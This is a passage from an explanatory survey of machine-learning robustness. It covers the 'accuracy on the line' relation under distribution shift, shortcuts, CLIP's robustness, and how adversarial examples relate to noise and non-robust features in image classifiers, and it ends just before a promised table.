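The new ImageNet photographs lowered every network's accuracy by a predictable amount. Recht and colleagues summarised the relation, in percentages, as

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2 .$$

*Accuracy on the Line* extended this observation to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and to many other shifts. When each model's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line below the diagonal. The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models. In the experiments on small photographs, training for longer, changing the model's size or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

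The line is straightest when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the number that has that share of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, form round Gaussian clouds centred at $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $-\boldsymbol\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\boldsymbol\theta$ answers with the sign of $\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf x$. Its accuracy on the probit scale is then

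$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})=\frac{\boldsymbol\theta^\top\boldsymbol\mu}{\sigma\|\boldsymbol\theta\|},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\boldsymbol\mu+\beta\boldsymbol\Delta$, where $\boldsymbol\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\boldsymbol\theta^\top\boldsymbol\Delta}{\|\boldsymbol\theta\|}.$$

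In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however they were trained. This argument depends on $\boldsymbol\Delta$ being independent of $\boldsymbol\theta$. If an adversary who knows the weights chooses $\boldsymbol\Delta$, the last term can be large, and the classifiers no longer lie on one line.

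Taori and colleagues drew a practical lesson from the line. A network that does better on shifted data may simply be a better network, so they measure robustness as the distance above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies on the standard and the shifted test set, $\beta(\cdot)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, and $\rho$ is the effective robustness. For example, the line given by the ImageNetV2 formula predicts 68.6% on the new test set for a network with 80% on the original, so a network that scores exactly that has an effective robustness of zero. If a second network has 76% on the original test set and also gets 68.6% on the new one, its effective robustness is 4.4 points, because the line predicts only 64.2%.

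The second network is still no more useful than the first, because it is equally accurate on new photographs and worse on old ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a treatment causes. A treatment that turned the first network into the second would have a relative robustness of zero. To be worthwhile, a treatment has to increase effective robustness and have positive relative robustness.

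In 2020, few training methods or architectures raised networks above the line. New architectures mostly moved networks along it. Specialized data augmentation, which trains networks on modified copies of the images, helped little on unaltered photographs, and a network's effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly ($r=0.24$) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The main exceptions were networks trained on far more data, but their gains were small. The best reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

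### Where the line breaks

Hospital slides do not follow the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and neither did pretraining on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation only reduced it. Two networks that score the same on familiar slides must differ somewhere in their weights, though their singular values may or may not show the difference. Language models have the same problem. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which copies of BERT, trained with different random seeds, did about equally well on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another but very differently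 on a harder one.

Random noise is another exception. When *Accuracy on the Line* added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the noise varied in the same directions as the images, the figure rose to 93%. The Gaussian model predicts this difference, because its line holds if the shift scales the data's variation equally in every direction, but not if it scales some directions more than others.

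On some data, classifiers that do better on familiar examples do worse on new ones. Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained by the makers of the hospital dataset, which differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer ten times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every group of classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals varied little, so the researchers repeated the procedure with a penalty that pushed 24 classifiers at a time to rely on different features. This widened the range of accuracies and made the downward trend clear, often alongside an upward one. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, then fell as accuracy at the training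 hospitals rose further.

Teney and colleagues also showed why earlier studies had missed these inverse relations. When they kept only classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a vertical strip and the falling trends were no longer visible. Many studies do something similar by selecting models for their accuracy on familiar data, which discards every model that is more robust but less accurate on that data. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

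Their explanation is that some features are reliable everywhere and others only in the training data. Suppose a classifier that uses an object's shape is right 80% of the time on any data, while one that uses the background is right 90% of the time on the training data but only 30% of the time on later data. Training favours the background classifier because it makes fewer errors on the training data, and so does anyone who picks models by their accuracy on a test set that resembles the training data. Teney and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression, in which adding one unreliable feature lowers the error on data like the training data and raises it on shifted data.

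Mislabelled training examples can reverse the line too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour partly indicated the label, then tested them on correctly labelled digits where colour was less informative. The line rose as usual when few training labels were wrong, but fell when many were. Stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels made the line rise again.

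### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image texture, background, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data as examples. A network that uses a shortcut can have high average accuracy and still fail on the inputs for which the shortcut is misleading.

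Networks can use shortcuts even when a reliable feature is available and easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two separate reasons for this in linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains neural networks. A correlation between, say, background and class skews both the geometry and the statistics of the training data, and either skew can lead the classifier to use the background even on an easy task.

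Plenty of evidence shows that image classifiers use such cues. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that networks relied on colour as well as background. In one case, a network confidently labelled a picture "banana", and changing the picture's colours corrected the prediction. They also cite a network that performed competitively on ImageNet even though it used no information about the position of each image patch, which suggests that local texture is often enough to classify ImageNet images.

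It is less clear how much of the failure these cues explain. If reliance on texture were the main problem on ImageNet-A, training on images with scrambled textures should help. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by repainting the training images in the styles of artworks, which greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. The best augmentation they tried, which pastes pieces of one image into another, reached 7.3%, and adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly. When they trained on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. If the whole set shared a few misleading cues, the network should have unlearned them more easily. More likely, networks misclassify the photographs for many different reasons, or the ResNet-50 in these experiments could not learn better features from so few examples.

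Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over all the shifted examples hides the harm done by shortcuts. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are mostly more accurate on shifted data too, and the two accuracies fall close to a straight line. This seemed to be evidence against shortcuts, because models that gained their accuracy by exploiting them should do worse on shifted data. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an optimiser to search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with accuracy on familiar data. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

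| Shifted test data | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

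The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones, so the positive trend comes from the remaining quarter. The networks with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged central chest region. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out were more like the training data, with centred bobcats in daylight.

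An optimiser that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had almost none, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. A negative correlation shows only that better models do worse on those examples. It does not identify a shortcut, and nobody has named one for most entries in the table. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues called the line "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the conference version they wrote more cautiously that it "can be" one.

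*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a benchmark does not contain the harmful shifts it is supposed to test if models' accuracy on its shifted data rises in a clean line with their accuracy on the original data. If this is right, the many comparisons in which ordinary training did as well as methods designed for robustness are weak evidence about those methods.

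Training on misleading cases can make a network less accurate on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, from the Llama and Qwen families, on growing numbers of images with misleading cues. Their accuracy rose on images with kinds of misleading cues they had not seen in training, but fell on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have replaced their old shortcuts with new ones.

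### Training data and the case of CLIP

If shortcuts come from the training data, training on other data should produce other failures. *Accuracy on the Line* tests this directly with networks trained only on ImageNet, which contains the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Nothing in their training should make these networks more accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test set than on a later replication of it. Their results lie on a different line from those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller gap between the two sets, but they are still less accurate on the replication. Part of the usual gap therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part remains because the replication is harder for these networks, although people do about equally well on both sets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet return to the usual line once they are fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

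Pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite images. The researchers conjecture that networks learn to ignore camera angle from ImageNet because its photos are taken from many angles. This would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from straight above.

CLIP is the most prominent case of a network above the line. OpenAI trained it on a very large set of captioned images from the web, and it can sort pictures into the ImageNet classes from the class names alone. Researchers considered several possible causes for its strong results on the shifted ImageNet test sets: the amount of data, the use of captions, the training objective (which matches each image to its caption) and the choice of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested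 these separately and concluded that the choice of images was the main cause, with other factors playing "a small or non-existent role". Its experiments included a version of ImageNet with captions, so that a network could learn from language while seeing the same pictures as an ordinary classifier. Replacing those pictures with YFCC, a collection from Flickr, changed robustness substantially.

Taori and colleagues had already found signs that the amount of training data has little effect on effective robustness. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, and a network trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Teney and colleagues explain that if a class appears mostly against one background, a larger sample from the same source will have the same imbalance.

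The choice of training images could explain CLIP's robustness in two ways. A varied training set might teach a network features that hold up anywhere, or it might contain pictures like those in the test sets, in which case the test data were never out of distribution. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second possibility by removing every training image more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. CLIP models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Close resemblance between individual training and test images is therefore not enough to explain CLIP's results.

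Even without near-copies of the test sketches, the training set in this experiment may still contain many other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the older test sets were meant to differ from ImageNet in style, but data collected across the web cover so many styles that they may well include those in the tests. A high score on a sketch test set could therefore equally mean that the network trained on sketches or that it can recognize them without that training. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing networks trained with and without an entire style, such as all drawings and paintings.

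## Are the adversarial and the natural failures the same problem?

So far, the two kinds of failure have had different explanations. Adversarial attacks exploit the slope of the network's error, while errors on new photographs often come from misleading cues in the training data. If a single weakness caused both, a defence against one should also help against the other.

### Random noise and the nearest error

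In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers studying adversarial and natural failures are working on essentially the same problem. They connect the two through random noise, which isn't designed to fool a particular network. For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

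Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ values. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so its errors fill the half-space on the far side, at some distance $d$ from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, which gives

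$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that length is 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about one brightness step. If the image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

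Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, but individual images can depart from it. For a photograph of a panda, the formula put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong class, found an "indri" at 0.024. Under the formula, an error that close would require the network to label about 38% of the noisy copies indris.

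The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume a flat boundary. For an error region of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A network would need an error rate $\mu$ below $10^{-15}$ to push that median distance beyond 5 at $\sigma=0.6$. The inequality applies only to noisy copies, so the argument for clean images relies on the measured fit.

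Training experiments mostly support this account. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under one type of noise from 59.3% to 82.8%, and training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks. Several defences that only hid the gradient did not improve accuracy under noise, so testing with noise is an easy check on new defences. The exception was an adversarially trained digit classifier, which got 78.2% right under strong noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but makes the network far from linear.

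Errors under noise differ from errors on ordinary test images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. When they approximated unlimited training data, the remaining test errors lay near this boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial errors lay almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So most adversarial examples in this task lay outside the range of natural images, and an ordinary test set would not include them.

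### Better in noise, worse in fog

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on some kinds of corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely reduced contrast.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains such losses by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. The researchers added one wave at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the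 researchers added noise made up of only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

Corruptions differ in the same respect. Noise alters fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and low contrast mainly affect the broad areas. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from that mixture.

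| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Average of all corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how you average the results across corruptions. Mean accuracy rises from 77% to 81%. But the benchmark's usual score divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. By that score, the adversarially trained network is 8% worse, because its error in fog is 2.7 times the ordinary network's. The choice among versions of adversarial training seems to matter less. In *Generalist++* (2025), four established versions scored between 75.1% and 75.9% on the same corruptions with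 a small network.

The frequency account failed one direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, where natural images have most of their content. The pattern may also vary between networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

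Adversarial perturbations are also not simply high-frequency noise. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the perturbations that fooled an ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, and those that fooled an adversarially trained one were mostly low-frequency. JPEG compression is a poor defence because it discards fine detail but leaves an attacker plenty of other frequencies to use.

### Unaltered photographs

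Resistance to attacks is an even poorer guide to how well networks handle shifts in unaltered photographs. Taori and colleagues compared networks with special training or extra data by their effective robustness, which is their accuracy on shifted data beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicts. Effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

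They found two exceptions. The first was a test that takes 20 neighbouring frames from a video and scores each network on the frame it handles worst, which resembles a weak attack. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. But they started from lower accuracy, and ordinary ResNet-50s still got more of the worst frames right, by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. The second exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings and sculptures. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

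Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on misleading cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf x$. The worst change of size $\epsilon$ increases the absolute error on an example to

$$|y-\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf x|+\epsilon\,\|\boldsymbol\theta\|_q .$$

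$\|\boldsymbol\theta\|_q$ is the length of $\boldsymbol\theta$ if the attacker has a limit on the total length of the change, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if the limit applies to each input separately.

Suppose that a background feature nearly duplicates an object feature in the training data. A model that relies only on the object has weights (1, 0), with length 1. Splitting the weight as (½, ½) gives almost the same predictions but reduces the length to 0.71, so an attacker with a limit on the perturbation's total length has 29% less effect. Adversarial training therefore favors the split, and the model then fails when the background changes. If the limit applies to each input separately, training doesn't favor the split, because the weights sum to 1 either way. But it does favor using the background if that feature has larger values. For example, if they are three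 times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives almost the same predictions and reduces the attacker's effect by two-thirds.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. For corrupted images, which keep their backgrounds, the ratio was about the same as for ordinary networks. For ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual settings, it was lower than for ordinary networks. This is weak evidence, because networks that are less accurate on ordinary images tend to have a lower ratio anyway. On ImageNetV2, for example, the line fitted to ordinary networks implies a ratio of 84% for a network with 76% accuracy and 77% for one with 60%.

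A more direct test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against large attacks with a limited total length lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained against attacks with a limited total length lost more points than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on each pixel did. The linear model predicts roughly this difference between the two types of attack.

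Shortcuts can protect against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly, so that red was a cue for five of the classes and green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. Reliance on misleading cues therefore cannot explain adversarial examples in general.

### Both measures on the same networks

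In the largest comparison, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, on both familiar and shifted images. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 27 points on shifted ImageNet ones. The network with the highest robust accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on shifted ones. Under most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with robust accuracy on familiar ones, just as ordinary accuracy does. But on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on familiar images was not clearly correlated with ordinary accuracy on shifted ones.

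| Network | Clean accuracy, familiar | Clean accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, familiar | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck was the leading defence against common corruptions at the time. It classified more than 80% of the shifted images correctly, but an attack could make it misclassify almost any of them. A network can therefore solve much of the distribution shift problem while making almost no progress on adversarial examples.

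Li and colleagues extended the straight lines to a network with perfect robust accuracy on familiar images, and forecast that it would reach 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. The forecast assumes that future methods will follow the same trend, which the researchers hope to change. Training on several kinds of data may help. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several domains and found that their robustness carried over to an unseen one. How well it carried over had little to do with how similar the domains looked.

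### Retraining for a new task

Adversarial training has a clearer benefit in *transfer learning*, where a network trained on one task is trained further on another. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks, object detection and the outlining of objects. The adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

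This does not contradict the losses under distribution shift, where the network is tested on different data with its weights fixed. In transfer learning, labelled examples from the new task show which of the network's features are useful there. These examples cannot help if they contain the same misleading cue. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layer of their networks to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Most of the adversarially trained networks then lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background did not match.

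### What the failures have in common

All these results can be true together because resistance to small changes does not guarantee resistance to large ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that adversarial robustness can serve as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions, but not where the attacker's measure of distance is a poor fit for the natural change. Noise at $\sigma=0.1$, for example, has a standard deviation about three times the usual attack limit on CIFAR-10. Beyond that limit, any benefit depends on what the network has learned to ignore, since ignoring fine detail helps with noise but not with fog.

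Natural shifts also come in different types. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) separates diversity shifts, in which incidental features such as drawing style take new values, from correlation shifts, in which familiar features no longer go with the same labels. It cites earlier work in which methods that did well on one type tended to do poorly on the other. Adversarially trained networks fit this pattern, since they do better on paintings and sculptures but worse on swapped backgrounds.

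The claim that adversarial and natural failures share a cause therefore holds best for random noise, but it does not hold for natural shifts in general. Where a network's decision boundary is roughly flat, noise and attacks push inputs into the same region of errors, and moving that region farther from the inputs reduces both kinds of failure.

The two failures could still be related more loosely. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks are fragile because ordinary training lets them use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. That could explain both failures, but the patterns involved need not be the same. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature that a tiny adversarial change can disrupt is not necessarily fragile under other shifts.

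## Do networks fail because they use patterns that people cannot see?

If ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that predicts the label, some of those patterns may be invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns are a main source of adversarial examples. They claim that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the labels of new photographs, and that a small perturbation can reverse them. On this view, a network that labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "cat" is working as it was trained to, because the perturbation replaced faint evidence for "dog" with faint evidence for "cat".

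### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb E_{(\mathbf x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\,y\,f(\mathbf x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

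$$\mathbb E_{(\mathbf x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{\boldsymbol\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. How furry an animal looks is probably a robust feature, because the fur is still visible after tiny changes to the pixels.

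### When robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already built a small model in which such features force a choice between accuracy and robustness, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak inputs follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

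When $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, a single weak input has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak inputs has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for high accuracy will use it. An attacker who can change every input by up to $2\eta=0.06$ can move the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects $x_1$, whose two values are 2 apart.

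No classifier can avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong input. At $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The reason is that an attacked example with a correct $x_1$ looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose $x_1$ happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Ordinary data contain 95 examples with a correct $x_1$ for every 5 with a wrong one, which gives the exchange rate of 19 to 1. More training data cannot help, because the bound holds for every classifier. In a version with slightly stronger weak inputs, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% ordinary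 and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that an ordinary linear classifier trained on handwritten digits gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the label. An adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose predictive power fell below a certain threshold.

Ilyas and colleagues added a second model, which ties the weakness to the shape of the data. Two Gaussian clouds lie at $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $-\boldsymbol\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, and the most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu$. It therefore relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little. Suppose $\boldsymbol\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The weights are then (1, 20), the accuracy is 98.7%, and the boundary lies only 0.25 from the centre of each cloud. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem,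 adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the size of the attack. At $1/\lambda=0.1$, the second weight falls from 20 times the first to 1.7 times. The boundary moves out to 0.67, and accuracy drops to 91%.

The account can hold even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

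### Two altered training sets

None of this shows that photographs contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether they do in two CIFAR-10 experiments that changed the training images but not the training method.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features. They adversarially trained a network and used it as a filter. For each training image $\mathbf x$, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced activations similar to those of $\mathbf x$ in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image the label of $\mathbf x$. The features that the robust network uses should now predict the label, but the other features should not, because they come from the unrelated image. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built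 a second set of images with an ordinary network as the filter.

The table shows accuracy on the original test images. The attacks limit the total length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each value by about two brightness steps.

| Training | Clean | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
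| Ordinary, robust-filtered images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%. This is strong evidence that the data matter, though adversarial training raises accuracy much more.

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
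2. For each training image, pick a target class and perturb the image, by a length of at most 0.5, until the network gives that class as its answer.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the picture is unchanged and the label is simply wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with their true labels.

With random target classes, the new network got 63.3% of clean images right, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, the researchers gave every image the label of the next class, so all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call clean dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right and gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network got 5.8% right and gave the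 shifted label 65.5% of the time. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, networks trained on images with the ordinary perturbations got 87.9% right with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones.

### Why perturbations would transfer

If the patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on the same task will tend to find the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network will also reverse them for another. This would also explain why different networks often make the same mistake, since the perturbation adds evidence for one wrong class.

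Ilyas and colleagues derived a test from this. They perturbed images to fool a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on the set with shifted labels. An architecture that learns well from this set must be good at learning the ResNet-50's non-robust features, so networks of that architecture trained on ordinary data should also be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Although five architectures is a small sample, the results matched this specific prediction.

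### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He looked for perturbations that fool one network $f$ but leave ten other networks $f_i$ of the same design with the right answer, by minimising

$$L(f,\mathbf x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb E_i\,[L(f_i,\mathbf x,y)] .$$

He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. Transfer in the table means that a freshly trained network also gives the target class.

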